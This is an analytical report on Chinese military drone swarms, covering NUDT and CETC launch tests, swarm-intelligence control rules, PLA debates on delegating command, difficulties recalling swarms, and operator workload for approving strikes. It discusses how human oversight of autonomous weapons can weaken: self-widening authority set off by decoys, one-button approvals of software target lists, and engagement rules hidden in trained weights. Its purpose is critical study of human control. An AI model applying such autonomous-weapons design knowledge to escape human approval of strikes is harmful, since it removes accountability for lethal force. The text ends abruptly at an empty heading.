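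The best public sign that such equipment has reached the PLA comes from NUDT. In January 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), state television showed an NUDT test in which 200 drones took off from several vehicles. 3DTested, relaying a South China Morning Post report, identifies the launcher as the Swarm-1, a vehicle that holds 48 drones. Its name and capacity suggest that it is the predecessor of CETC's Swarm-2. If so, a PLA institution has used at least five of these vehicles, since four hold only 192 drones. But NUDT is a university that develops and tests technology, so its use of the launchers does not mean that a brigade has them, with trained crews and enough drones to replace wartime losses.

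## Swarm intelligence and the chain of command

A brigade that received such launchers would need a way to give orders to a group of aircraft that partly organizes itself. Chinese engineers borrow the idea of self-organization from animals. They have two terms for it, 集群智能 and 群体智能, both translated as "swarm intelligence", which means useful group behavior that arises when simple individuals follow local rules. Kania found in her Jamestown Foundation article that writers used the two terms more or less interchangeably. The military has been interested in the idea since at least 2016, when the Central Military Commission's equipment department listed self-organizing networks for "bee swarm" drones in its research funding guidelines.

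### Fish, wolves and birds

Zhang and Wang start from how animals behave in groups. Fish looking for food gather by exchanging signals with the fish near them, and when a predator comes they scatter, which divides its attention. Drones can imitate the gathering by passing information only to their neighbors until all of them share a heading and a formation. In their account, wolves hunt behind a lead wolf that tracks the prey and gives orders while the pack divides up the work. The equivalent in a swarm is a lead drone with better sensors, whose path the others follow.

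Zhang and Wang add a rule for avoiding collisions. Each drone moves as if a force were pushing it away from any neighbor or obstacle that comes too close. They don't link this rule to a particular animal, but engineers often illustrate it with birds because the computer animator Craig Reynolds used a similar rule to simulate flocks in 1987. The drones then have three local rules: move together, be drawn to a goal, and avoid collisions.

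In this example, simple rules produce a pattern that nobody ordered. Four quadcopters, A to D, are watching a target. Each flies toward it and stops 100 meters away. Each matches its neighbors' speed, so the group stays together if the target moves. To keep clear of the others, each drone also moves along the 100-meter circle around the target, covering half the distance to the point midway between the drones on either side of it. All four arrive from the same side, spaced 20 degrees apart as seen from the target. The table shows the gaps between them.

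| Adjustments made | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20° | 20° | 20° | 300° |
| One | 90° | 20° | 90° | 160° |
| Two | 90° | 55° | 90° | 125° |
| Three | 90° | 72.5° | 90° | 107.5° |

The gaps between the four drones approach 90 degrees, and the drones surround the target, although they have no instruction to do so. If an enemy shoots one down, the other three follow the same rules and spread out to 120 degrees apart.

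An officer who knows the rules can predict this ring, so she may foresee behavior that nobody ordered. To predict which drone will end up north of the target, she would also need to know where each one started. With 100 drones and an enemy who shoots back, she would have to rely on simulations, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

### Duan Haibin and the bird-flock review

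Duan Haibin is a leading Chinese specialist in basing drone control on animal behavior. He works at Beihang University in Beijing, which Kania describes as closely linked to military aerospace development. In 2018 he and Qiu Huaxin published a book on controlling drone swarms through swarm intelligence. In 2022 he and two other colleagues modeled how drones could encircle a target on how wolves position themselves when hunting.

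The animals in Duan's papers sometimes stand for candidate answers to an engineering problem rather than for drones. In "pigeon-inspired optimization", a method he has used for years, each "pigeon" is one such candidate, such as a group of controller settings. The method moves the candidates step by step toward the best ones found so far. Duan and his colleagues have used it to tune a drone's automatic landing, which involves no swarm, and to guide a flock of drones between obstacles. The word "pigeon" in a paper's title is therefore poor evidence that the drones organize themselves.

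*Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on drone swarms modeled on bird flocks. Its five authors include Duan and the lead author, He Ming, who is at the PLA's Army Engineering University. The review divides the techniques into layered control, which copies the ranks within a flock, interaction control, which copies how birds respond to one another, and behavior control, which copies the rules by which they move. The biology suits an army better than one might expect from the word "swarm," because pigeon flocks have leaders. Research cited in the review found that pigeons switch between following leaders and treating their neighbors as equals, depending on the route. In a swarm with ranks, an officer could give orders to a few lead drones instead of all 200.

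He and his colleagues also propose controlling a swarm through "phase transitions", in which a whole group abruptly switches from one pattern to another. They cite a 1995 simulation of such a change by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues. Each particle took the average direction of its neighbors plus a random error. With large errors, the particles wandered in all directions, but once the errors were small enough, they moved off together. A commander might trigger such a change by adjusting one setting for the whole swarm. But near the threshold, a small disturbance could have the same effect as an order.

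### The conflict with command

The argument that swarm intelligence conflicts with military command starts from the fact that nobody orders emergent behavior in detail. The officer in the example orders the drones to watch a target, and the rules produce the encirclement. The second premise is that an army answers for what it orders. Lim cites a 2025 *PLA Daily* article according to which only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. It follows that a commander can answer for a swarm only if somebody has limited its behavior beforehand, so that everything it might do falls within her order. Without such limits, commanders have less control, and the swarm does things that no officer ordered.

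But commanders are responsible for more than what they order. A captain who sends a platoon into a village doesn't choose which door each soldier opens, and she is still responsible if she should have foreseen a crime and did nothing to prevent it. She must be able to foresee the range of things her unit might do and restrain it. She can do this with four quadcopters watching a target, but it is doubtful that she could with a large armed swarm that an enemy is trying to confuse. So the conclusion holds in a weaker form: the less a commander can foresee, the tighter the limits must be, or the more reliably she must be able to step in.

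Many decisions that no commander ordered are also harmless. He and colleagues describe an American test in which one real drone and five simulated ones searched an area. When a simulated enemy entered it, the group decided on its own which aircraft would break away and carry out air-to-air tactics. Few officers would insist on making that choice themselves, and they would care much more about who had defined the enemy.

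PLA authors worry about disorder. In the *PLA Daily* article *管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* ("A look at the inner mechanisms of intelligentized battle management"), Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin (2026) write that many units operating close together can act at the wrong moment, enter one another's airspace and interfere with one another's signals. Scattered units that have incomplete information, or that the enemy has deceived, may judge the same situation differently. If each then adjusts its actions without constraint, coordination across the whole force can break down. Zhang Long and colleagues do not conclude that people should direct every unit, because they think a rigid plan copes badly with surprises. In November 2026, the *PLA Daily* article *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("Uncertainty in intelligentized command") warned that new technology had made uncertainty in command less visible and embedded it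 in every link of the chain.

### Stepping in, translating orders and setting limits

Under command by intervention, machines act by default and a person steps in at chosen moments. Lim finds essentially this arrangement in *PLA Daily*. Stepping in is useful only if there is enough time for it to take effect. Suppose a drone begins its dive 600 meters from the target at 50 meters per second, so that it hits after 12 seconds. If the picture takes one second to reach the officer, she needs ten seconds to judge it, and her order takes one second to get back, the cancellation arrives at the moment of impact, or not at all if the enemy jams the link.

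Intervening in a self-organizing group also has side effects. When the officer in the earlier example pulls one drone off the ring, the other three move too, although she gave them no order. To predict the effects, she has to understand the drones' rules nearly as well as the engineers who wrote them.

Another Chinese answer is to rewrite orders in a form that machines can carry out. A 2023 *PLA Daily* article on combining crewed and uncrewed units described a modest version, in which a drone would receive a starting state, an end state and constraints on what happens in between. Zhang Long and colleagues go further. The commander would state a general intention, and planning software would break it down into subtasks and a sequence of actions, with hard limits such as boundaries on movement and periods of silence. They want nothing to be lost between the idea and the action.

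That is too much to expect, because orders leave things out. Liu Fan (2026), in the *PLA Daily* story *任务面前多想想* ("Think a little more when given a task"), describes a company commander who gave a squad leader a week to prepare "all the equipment" for a training course. The squad leader had the training gear ready within two or three days, but no life jackets, life rings or first-aid kits. He had never done support work and didn't realize that "all" included them. The commander found the mistake during an inspection.

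Planning software that receives the order "suppress the air defenses on the coast" has to fill a similar gap, such as whether the order covers the radar at a civilian airport. The software turns its interpretation into a precise instruction, which no longer shows that the original order was vague. An officer who commented on Liu's story recommended having subordinates repeat the main points of a task back to their superior. For a swarm, this would mean showing the commander the finished plan in words she can check. Checking it would take some of the time that Zhang Long and colleagues hope to save.

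Limits set before launch are the most developed of the three answers. Zhang Long and colleagues would let each unit change its methods, switch functions and rearrange its tactics within set boundaries. The system would adjust other units only if a local problem exceeded a threshold and might affect the whole mission. Zhang and colleagues also want to load every unit beforehand with the same engagement rules, coordination plans and target descriptions, so that units still rank threats in nearly the same way when they cannot communicate. Each unit would follow its neighbors' movements with cameras and infrared sensors, much as fish respond to the fish beside them.

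Simple software can enforce a boundary on a map by comparing it with the drone's position and turning the drone back. But the boundary does not limit what the drone may attack inside it. The engagement rules have to do that, and Zhang Long and colleagues would encode these rules partly in "parameter weights", numbers that a program acquires in training and that an officer cannot read the way she reads an order.

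Loading the same model into every drone also gives every drone the same blind spots. If ten drones judge independently and each has a one in ten chance of mistaking a bus for a missile launcher, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If they run the same model and see the bus from the same side, the chance is close to one in ten. A shared model reduces disagreement between units, but an enemy decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the rest.

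*PLA Daily* argued in 2019 that smart weapons do not reduce the human role, because people have transferred some of their own functions into the weapon. This account fits limits set before launch fairly well. But the people who make the transfer are mostly engineers, so a commander who cannot examine and change the limits is answering for other people's decisions when she answers for the strike.

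### The 2026 debate on delegation

Commanders have also long had to decide how much to delegate to human subordinates, a question *PLA Daily* discussed repeatedly in 2026. In *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), published in June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) warned officers not to let better information tempt them into controlling everything. They wrote that too much intervention stifles the initiative of subordinate commanders and units, and that the degree of control should depend on the mission, the surroundings and the subordinates' ability.

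DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that at least four articles on giving frontline commanders more freedom appeared from 30 July onward. The July article called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". In mission command, which comes from Western armies, the superior sets the goal and the subordinate chooses how to reach it, so dispersed units can carry out their superior's intent without real-time orders.

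Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin (2026) made the most detailed proposal on 18 October, in *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* ("Drawing combat power from 'flexible command'"). They wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking, and that large, fixed headquarters were easy to find and hit. They argued that a unit that already holds authority can fight on after losing its headquarters. Shi and Zhao want a frontline unit's authority to widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again when the situation settles. However, they keep centralized, unified command as the premise, and strategic and campaign-level operations stay under it.

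On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, of the Air Force Research Institute, described how Ukrainian units use Delta, a battlefield system for sharing targeting data. A unit can strike without further approval if the target is inside its assigned area and a superior has delegated the authority beforehand. DroneXL notes that the article ran on the newspaper's page about foreign militaries, so it is evidence of interest in the Ukrainian method, not of a new rule for Chinese troops.

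The Party's control of the army complicates any such change. A Communist Party committee inside each PLA unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, the Party's representative. Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, asks whether this system is too rigid for mission command. The Royal Australian Air Force, summarizing a report by the US research organization RAND, considers the possibility that the PLA is already moving toward mission command, a shift that would make it harder to paralyze Chinese forces by striking their headquarters.

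Recent purges at the top of the PLA give reason to doubt that Xi Jinping will give captains more freedom. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim writes that five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were by then gone, and he reads the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts human commanders.

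### From officers to machines

These articles are about human subordinates, and only some of their reasoning, including the arguments about speed and survival, applies to drones. A swarm that has to wait for approval may miss a moving target, as a company of soldiers would, and a swarm that depends on one headquarters stops working when the enemy destroys that headquarters.

The case for trusting a subordinate's judgment applies poorly to drones. Liu's squad leader could have asked what "all the equipment" meant, and after his mistake he lay awake over it and took advice from a colleague. A sergeant who commented on the story praised soldiers who look past the wording of an order to its purpose, but most officers would consider a drone defective if it did this with a strike order.

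Party control might favor the use of machines. A Party committee can't meet during a 12-second dive, but it can spend a week approving a swarm's limits before launch. Software also has no political loyalties, and Lim thinks the PLA is turning to AI partly in the hope that machines will compensate for commanders whom Xi does not trust. The Party could therefore give a swarm freedom that it refuses a captain. Its committees would then need members who understand what a swarm can do within the approved limits.

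Shi and Zhao's idea of authority that widens automatically in an emergency is the riskiest to transfer to a swarm. A captain under sudden attack has to judge whether the threat is real, and she can expect to explain her decision afterward. In a swarm, the software that detects the threat would also lift its own limits. If it mistook a flock of birds for incoming drones, that error alone would lift them, and an enemy could try to cause it with decoys. Fixed limits avoid this danger, but they would restrict the swarm in the emergencies for which Shi and Zhao want more freedom.

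## Central, layered and distributed control of a swarm

An officer does not need a radio to enforce limits she set on a swarm before launch, but any later order has to reach the drones. Whether an order can reach them depends on the swarm's control architecture, meaning which drones exchange information and whose instructions they follow. Chinese engineers work with four basic architectures and often combine them in one swarm.

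In central coordination, which Zhang and Wang call a "centralized swarm", one computer plans for the whole group. In layered coordination, a few lead drones or a mothership receive the instructions, and the other drones follow. Coordination by consensus needs no leader. Each drone compares a value, such as its heading, with its neighbors' values and adjusts it until they all match. In purely local reaction, the drones exchange no messages, and each responds only to what its own sensors detect. Zhang and Wang's "distributed swarm" could use either layers or consensus, so it may or may not have leaders.

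| Architecture | Where a human order enters | What a failure does | Which drones a recall reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordination | At the central computer | Losing the center ends all coordination; losing one link isolates one drone | Those whose own link to the center works |
| Layered coordination | At the lead drones or mothership | Losing a leader strands its followers unless another drone takes over | Those whose leader receives it and is still leading them |
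| Agreement among equals | At any drone that can receive it | Lost links can split the swarm into parts that agree separately | Those still connected to a drone that received it, if the drones pass it on |
| Local reaction | In the rules, before launch | Losing one drone changes little | None, unless the drones carry a separate receiver |

Even under central control, which looks like the easiest design for recalling a swarm, a recall order may not reach every drone. If a ground station sends one recall to 21 drones over separate links, each with a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all 21 receive it is only 34 percent. If the station makes up to three attempts to reach each drone, stopping once the drone confirms, the chance rises above 99 percent, but only if the failures are independent. A jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the next two.

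### How one fixed value steers a group

In the basic consensus rule, each drone *i* repeatedly updates its value *x*ᵢ:

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ε Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

The sum covers every neighbor *j* whose signals the drone can receive, and ε sets how far the drone moves at each step. Much of the mathematics comes from American universities. *Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments* (Xiang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2004 paper by Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray and a 2005 paper by Wei Ren and Randal Beard.

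For example, three drones, A, B and C, might have headings of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Each receives the other two drones' headings, and ε is one third, so each adopts the average of the three. After one step, they all have a heading of 30 degrees.

If an officer now fixes C's heading at 60 degrees, C stops responding to A and B, but they keep averaging as before.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
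| Start | 0° | 30° | 60° |
| 1 | 30° | 30° | 60° |
| 2 | 40° | 40° | 60° |
| 3 | 46.7° | 46.7° | 60° |
| 10 | 59.2° | 59.2° | 60° |

After the first step, A and B close a third of the remaining gap each time, and they settle at 60 degrees. The officer has turned all three aircraft by giving an order only to C, although A and B have no instruction to obey C.

A fault can steer the group in the same way. If A's heading sticks at 0 degrees while the officer holds C at 60, B settles at 30 because the rule gives A's faulty heading as much weight as the officer's. If C's radio fails at the start, A and B never receive the officer's heading and settle at 15 degrees, the average of their own.

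Drones have to handle a recall order differently, because they cannot average "continue" and "return". Each drone has to pass the order unchanged to its neighbors and check that it came from its own side, since an enemy could otherwise recall the swarm.

### Leaders and followers

Leader-follower control makes some drones subordinate to others. A follower has an assigned place relative to its leader, say 40 meters behind and 20 meters to the right, and steers toward that place. It needs no information about the route or the mission. If the leader turns for home, followers in formation turn too, so a recall order can bring back drones that never received it. The leader's return does not bring back a drone that has already left formation to attack.

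*Hierarchical control method for affine formation of fixed-wing UAV swarm* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a method, developed largely at NUDT, in which the positions of a few key drones determine the shape of the whole formation. In two dimensions, three leaders that are not in a line are enough. A follower assigned to the midpoint between two leaders stays at the midpoint when they move apart, so an operator can stretch, shrink or turn a large formation by moving three aircraft. However, an error in one leader's position shifts every follower whose place depends on it.

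### NUDT's flights with 21 drones

The same university ran some of the best-documented Chinese swarm flights, using fixed-wing drones with a 1.8-meter wingspan. In *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe flying up to 21 of them together under a mixture of consensus and leader-follower control.

The drones take off one after another and circle at several altitudes until all have joined. Those at the same altitude form a subgroup, and the subgroups use consensus to line up at the same angle around the circle, speeding up or slowing down as needed. Equal averaging, in which each subgroup gives the others' angles equal weight, can fail here. If three subgroups are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each has one subgroup 120 degrees ahead and another 120 degrees behind, so the two corrections cancel out and the gaps don't close. Wang and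 colleagues therefore have the algorithm pick one subgroup as the leader, which ignores the others' angles while they align with it. Once the angles are close, the subgroups use equal averaging.

For the formation flight, the 21 drones formed three groups, each with two leaders and five followers. Each of the six leaders followed its own list of waypoints and adjusted its speed so that all six would reach their next waypoints together. Each drone could exchange messages with at most its eight nearest neighbors, which limits radio traffic. If 200 drones were all linked directly to each other, they would need 19,900 links, but with eight neighbors each they would need at most 800.

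The leaders stayed within 10 meters of their routes, about half a second's flight at cruising speed. A companion paper, *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), reports that the average position error stayed around 10 meters in flights of 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 drones. This is good evidence that the design works for about 20 drones, but it does not show that it would work for 200. One of the formations spelled "Ba-Yi", or "eight-one", for 1 August, the PLA's founding day. In a separate test, three drones recognized a ground target and circled it at a distance of 100 meters, spaced 120 degrees apart. When a building blocked one drone's view, the others could still see the target. None of the flights included an attack.

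Wang and colleagues call their flight possibly the first, at least in China, in which more than 20 fixed-wing drones flew in formation using distributed algorithms, although CETC had already flown 119. They write that in most earlier studies, each drone followed a path that a ground station had calculated beforehand and shared no information with the others. Such a flight can look the same from the ground as a coordinated one. Chinese media had described CETC's 2016 swarm as a network without a center, so Wang and colleagues either doubted this or did not know of published evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues list five Chinese aerial projects and describe only one as having a distributed architecture, a 2018 flight of 20 drones that was probably part of the NUDT series.

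### Recalling the NUDT swarm

In Liu and colleagues' design, a single commander at the ground station plots the swarm's routes, monitors the drones and sends high-level commands such as "search targets" and "track targets". The station waits for acknowledgment of each command before sending the next, and it triggers a preset safety response if it detects an error. A supervising program on each drone passes the command to the right part of the software and can block actions that don't fit the drone's current state. Avoiding a collision takes priority over the mission, so a drone might carry out a recall several seconds late.

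The design has three radio channels. The first carries commands and coordination messages and reacts fast but has little capacity. The second carries images and video, and the third lets people steer each drone by remote control if there is an accident. The third channel gives this distributed swarm a form of central control as a backup, and a second way to recall a drone that has lost contact with its neighbors. But people would struggle to fly 21 drones home by hand at once, and an enemy can jam the manual channel too. Neither NUDT paper reports a test of a recall or of the manual channel after the main one had failed.

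Wang and colleagues write that their formation control is reasonably robust against lost messages and failed drones, and that it remains stable if communication delays stay within a bound. A permanently cut link does not meet that condition. A swarm can also hold formation while flying toward a place its commander no longer wants it to go, so the commander still needs a working way to recall it. *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review by members of the same team, treats command of the swarm as a technical problem separate from formation flight and networking.

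Landing a swarm also takes time. In the 21-drone flight that Liu and colleagues timed, all the drones were in the air 110 seconds after the launch command, but they landed one by one, at an average of 21.7 seconds each. At that rate, landing all 21 takes about seven and a half minutes, and landing 200 on one strip would take 72 minutes, longer than the drones' nominal endurance of one hour. Without more landing strips, some drones could therefore be lost even if all of them received the recall order.

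### Swarms that split and merge

A swarm is harder to recall once it has divided. *A review on fission-fusion behavior in unmanned aerial vehicle swarm systems* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines methods for making a swarm split into groups and rejoin. A swarm can split when its drones follow different leaders, receive different tasks or respond to an outside stimulus, such as a threat. Engineers can also split it by changing the forces that attract drones to each other or push them apart, or by cutting some of the links in the network.

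Many of these control methods still need a center, despite the frequent discussion of decentralization in Chinese writing on swarms. Ding and colleagues at Beihang University sort the methods into nine families, five for identical drones and four for mixed swarms. They associate six of the nine with a control center, global control or centralized planning. Another, based on forces between drones, works with or without a center. The last two are response to a stimulus and networks trained in advance. The tally counts kinds of method, so it does not show how often engineers use each one or what the PLA has chosen.

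Ding and colleagues recommend most of the center-based methods for small swarms. Response to a stimulus is the only method for which they explicitly set no limit on swarm size, and it gives a commander little to adjust after launch. An army that wants very large swarms therefore has a technical reason to accept less control over them. Layered designs like NUDT's are an attempt to avoid choosing between size and control by having the commander direct only the leaders.

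Suppose 20 drones split around an air-defense site into groups of 12 and eight, and only the larger group stays within radio range. If the commander recalls the swarm, the 12 receive the order and turn back while the other eight continue. If the groups later meet, they will have conflicting orders, and the software needs a rule for choosing between them, such as obeying the most recent order it can verify. If the drones split on their own in response to a threat, the commander may not know how many groups she has to reach.

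### Hongshan and command over 2,600 kilometers

The Hongshan mission management system combines central planning with self-organizing groups. It is made by Aerospace Times Feihong, part of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The first version, shown at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, focused on coordinated drone flights. The company plans to show an upgraded version at the next Zhuhai show, from 7 to 13 December 2026. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the new version can connect drones, ground vehicles and boats, merge their reconnaissance, simulate the battlefield and generate strike plans with AI. The company also says that different types of equipment will form groups on their own and coordinate as conditions change.

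For the show, the company plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometers away, using satellites and drone data links. Liang writes that the commands will arrive "almost instantly". Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator whom she quotes, says the equipment at the far end must be able to make its own decisions to compensate for satellite delays.

His argument works better for flying than for attacking. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometers up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive. That is too slow for avoiding collisions, a risk NUDT's drones assess within 50 milliseconds. But the delay makes little difference when an officer needs ten seconds to judge a target, or sends a recall several minutes before an attack.

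The demonstration may show that the link works without jamming. It will show less about control in combat, because the company plans to simulate the full operational sequence. Liang does not say who would approve the AI-generated strike plans, or what a self-formed group in Inner Mongolia would do if a stop order from Zhuhai did not arrive.

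## One operator and many drones

NUDT's 21-drone swarm had a single commander at its ground station. In January 2026 state television reported that one person could control more than 200 of the university's drones. *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's China center, dates the broadcast to 20 January (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026).

Neither the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which relayed a South China Morning Post report, nor 3DTested reports how many drones each 48-drone Swarm-1 truck launched. After takeoff, the drones divided scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles among themselves. Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher, told CCTV that they did this through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". The university had trained the swarm on simulators and in real flights, and says the drones can keep searching when jammed.

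Much less is known about what the operator did. DroneXL says the footage shows a single operator directing 200 drones, while NDTV says it shows researchers watching the drones' live status on a screen. NDTV also refers to a single soldier, but the CCTV sentence it quotes begins "Even a single person can control". That is a claim about what the system allows, so it doesn't establish whether one person ran the flight alone. DroneXL reasons that an operator in such a system sets objectives and monitors progress, while software handles routes, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. This is plausible, but DroneXL is inferring it from how swarms usually work.

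The published accounts do not mention whether any drone hit a target, who chose or approved targets, how many orders the operator gave or how often she had to correct something. Who approves targets matters more because each drone could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. If a drone can switch without human approval, an officer who sends out 150 scouts and 50 attackers may soon be responsible for 80 attackers. DroneXL suspects that the test took place in clear weather over terrain the engineers had already mapped, and points out that nobody could take over 200 flight paths by hand if the automation failed.

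### What control can mean at 200 to one

"Controlling" a drone can mean anything from moving its rudder to telling its swarm what to look for. The table shows how many orders 200 drones need under each of four arrangements.

| What the operator controls | Example of an order | Orders for 200 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's movements | "Climb and turn left" | A constant stream to every drone |
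| Each drone's task | "Drone 17, search this square" | 200 |
| The task of each group of 20 | "Group 3, circle the bridge" | 10 |
| One goal for the whole swarm | "Find the launchers in this valley" | 1 |

*Commanding the Swarm*, published in 2015 by the Washington research institute CNAS, argued that control has to shift toward the swarm as a whole as the number of drones grows. NUDT's claim is credible only for the methods in the last two rows of the table. CETC's Atlas, which is supposed to let one person control 96 drones, appears to use the method in the third row. In a Chinese report carried by Huanqiu, the engineer Zhang Wei describes one group sealing off an area, another searching and tracking, and a third circling in reserve to replace losses.

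None of the four rows shows who picks the targets. A swarm with a single goal may still wait for approval, and a drone with its own task may still choose its target. An operator ratio, the number of drones one person is said to control, is therefore weak evidence about human control over strikes.

The best-documented test at a similar scale is American. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that the arms company Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, DARPA's program for swarms in cities. In the final experiment, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user chose from a library of tactics, such as an "overhead scan", in which the software divides an area into regions and sends drones to each.

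That user worked with people in four other roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and made the plan, which the operator turned into tactics. A "health engineer" monitored the network, repaired faults remotely and could command individual vehicles at the operator's request, which spared her from handling many of the exceptions herself. A field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and maintained the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues arrived at these roles over five large field experiments by finding out how much one person could handle without being overloaded. With only one person in each of the five roles, the ratio falls from 174 vehicles per person to about 35. It can't be compared with the ratio in NUDT's broadcast without a similar list of staff.

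### How many drones one person can look after

Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many similar robots one person can manage. Taranta and colleagues attribute it to a 2003 paper by Olsen and Goodrich. The formula is

FO = NT/IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a drone can be left alone before its performance drops too far, and IT, the interaction time, is how long it needs the operator's attention. If a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to 12 others before she has to return to it. She can therefore manage 13.

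An operator who attends to 200 drones in turn, for 5 seconds each, would need drones that can fly alone for 995 seconds, or more than 16 minutes. If they can fly alone for only one minute, she has 0.3 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a status line.

The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. In combat they are likely to need it simultaneously, for example when air defenses open fire. If all 13 drones need attention at once, the operator takes a minute to get to the last one. She may be able to manage 13 drones on a quiet patrol but far fewer in combat.

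Experiments have found limits in this range. Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task, and found little benefit beyond about eight robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which summarizes their work, adds that the limit depends heavily on the task and that in some tasks the benefit does not level off. Other research cited by Taranta and colleagues puts the limit at eight to 12.

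Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality display for supervising a fleet of drones on inspection flights. In pilot studies, each drone needed the operator about once every 263 seconds. Taking over a drone by hand after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation took about 38 seconds, including five seconds to grasp the situation. If every interruption took that long, one person could manage about seven drones. Other interruptions, such as relaunching a drone after charging, took different amounts of time, and the researchers chose fleets of five, 10 and 15 for their main study.

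Group orders let one operator control many more drones. If the operator in the first example manages 13 groups of 20 drones instead of 13 single drones, she controls 260 drones with no more effort. This works when the same order suits the whole group. Taranta and colleagues mention a case where it doesn't, in which two robots push a box by its corners and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

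### Forty-eight approvals

Grouping drones also does not reduce the work of approving strikes, because each target needs its own judgment. If one Swarm truck launches 48 attack drones, each drone finds a different target, and the operator takes 10 seconds to judge each target, the approvals take eight minutes. In that time, a target driving at 30 kilometers per hour moves four kilometers, and a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour, the top speed 3DTested gives for the newer Swarm-2, covers 13 kilometers. At the same rate, approvals for 200 attack drones would take 33 minutes.

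Whether eight minutes is too long depends on how quickly the targets appear. If the swarm finds its 48 targets over half an hour, one appears every 37.5 seconds on average, and the operator can keep up by spending about a quarter of her time on approvals. In a saturation attack, where everything is meant to arrive within seconds to overwhelm a defense, she can't keep up unless she approves the targets beforehand. Prior approval is realistic for a radar station but much less so for a truck.

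The army could also assign more people. Four officers would review the 48 targets in two minutes, and a force with 48 attack drones can probably spare three more officers. The delay is therefore a better argument against having one person control many drones, which is what the Chinese broadcasts advertise, than against having people approve strikes.

A shortcut would be to show all 48 targets on one screen with a single approval button. If the operator still takes 10 seconds, she spends about 0.2 seconds on each target, so her formal approval of every strike is in practice approval of the software's list. Command by intervention has the same limit.

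### Maps, gestures and gaze

Most interface research aims to shorten the interaction time. If an operator needs 2.5 seconds to give an order instead of 5, the fan-out in the first example rises from 13 to 25. Giving orders faster does not shorten the 10 seconds she needs to decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, but a better picture or information about what the vehicle did before the drone arrived might.

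The simplest way to direct a group of drones is to draw on a map. In the Northrop Grumman system, the operator sketches tactics and boundaries on a laptop, a touchscreen or a virtual-reality display, much as officers draw plans on paper. A boundary gives the operator influence over where an attack can happen, but a machine may still make the choices within it. Taranta and colleagues describe how a drone on its way to a place might detect a danger it cannot escape, interrupt its movement and "engage the threat". An operator who had drawn only a route would then have set off an attack she had not ordered.

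Hand gestures can replace a touchscreen for some commands. *HGIC* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a project at Kent State University in Ohio, used an ordinary camera to track 21 points on the operator's hand and translated hand signs into orders for a simulated swarm. The operator could order the swarm to change formation, split, search an area or chase a target. Finding the hand in a picture took 34 milliseconds on average, and the remaining steps took at most one millisecond each.

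An operator would notice a longer delay. To avoid acting on a stray movement, the program queues 20 confident readings before it issues a command, then ignores the next 50 frames. At about 37 milliseconds per frame, filling the queue takes three-quarters of a second and the pause lasts almost two seconds. That is still quick enough for directing a swarm.

The same program shows that such an interface can add little to a person's control over which targets the drones follow. The operator selects the chase mode, and the drones start following a target once it comes within range. The researchers assume the target is another drone. The operator has no sign for choosing one target over another. A pointing gesture could be added, but she would need to see both targets to use it.

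Gestures can also belong to any row of the earlier table. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* has one set of gestures for steering a single drone up, down and sideways, and another for ordering it to "collect" or "drive" a group of ground robots, as a sheepdog does with sheep. The second set is smaller because the drone works out the movements itself, but the person still has to tell it when to avoid obstacles and when to recalculate its goals.

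Eye tracking seems more promising for choosing targets, since people naturally look at the thing they mean. Hu and colleagues group it with gestures as cheap and easy to learn but limited to short, basic commands. It is also harder to use for strikes, because an operator has to look at a bus to decide that it isn't a launcher, and the system must not treat her look as consent to attack. A separate confirmation, such as a button, solves this but brings back some of the delay.

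### Brain signals

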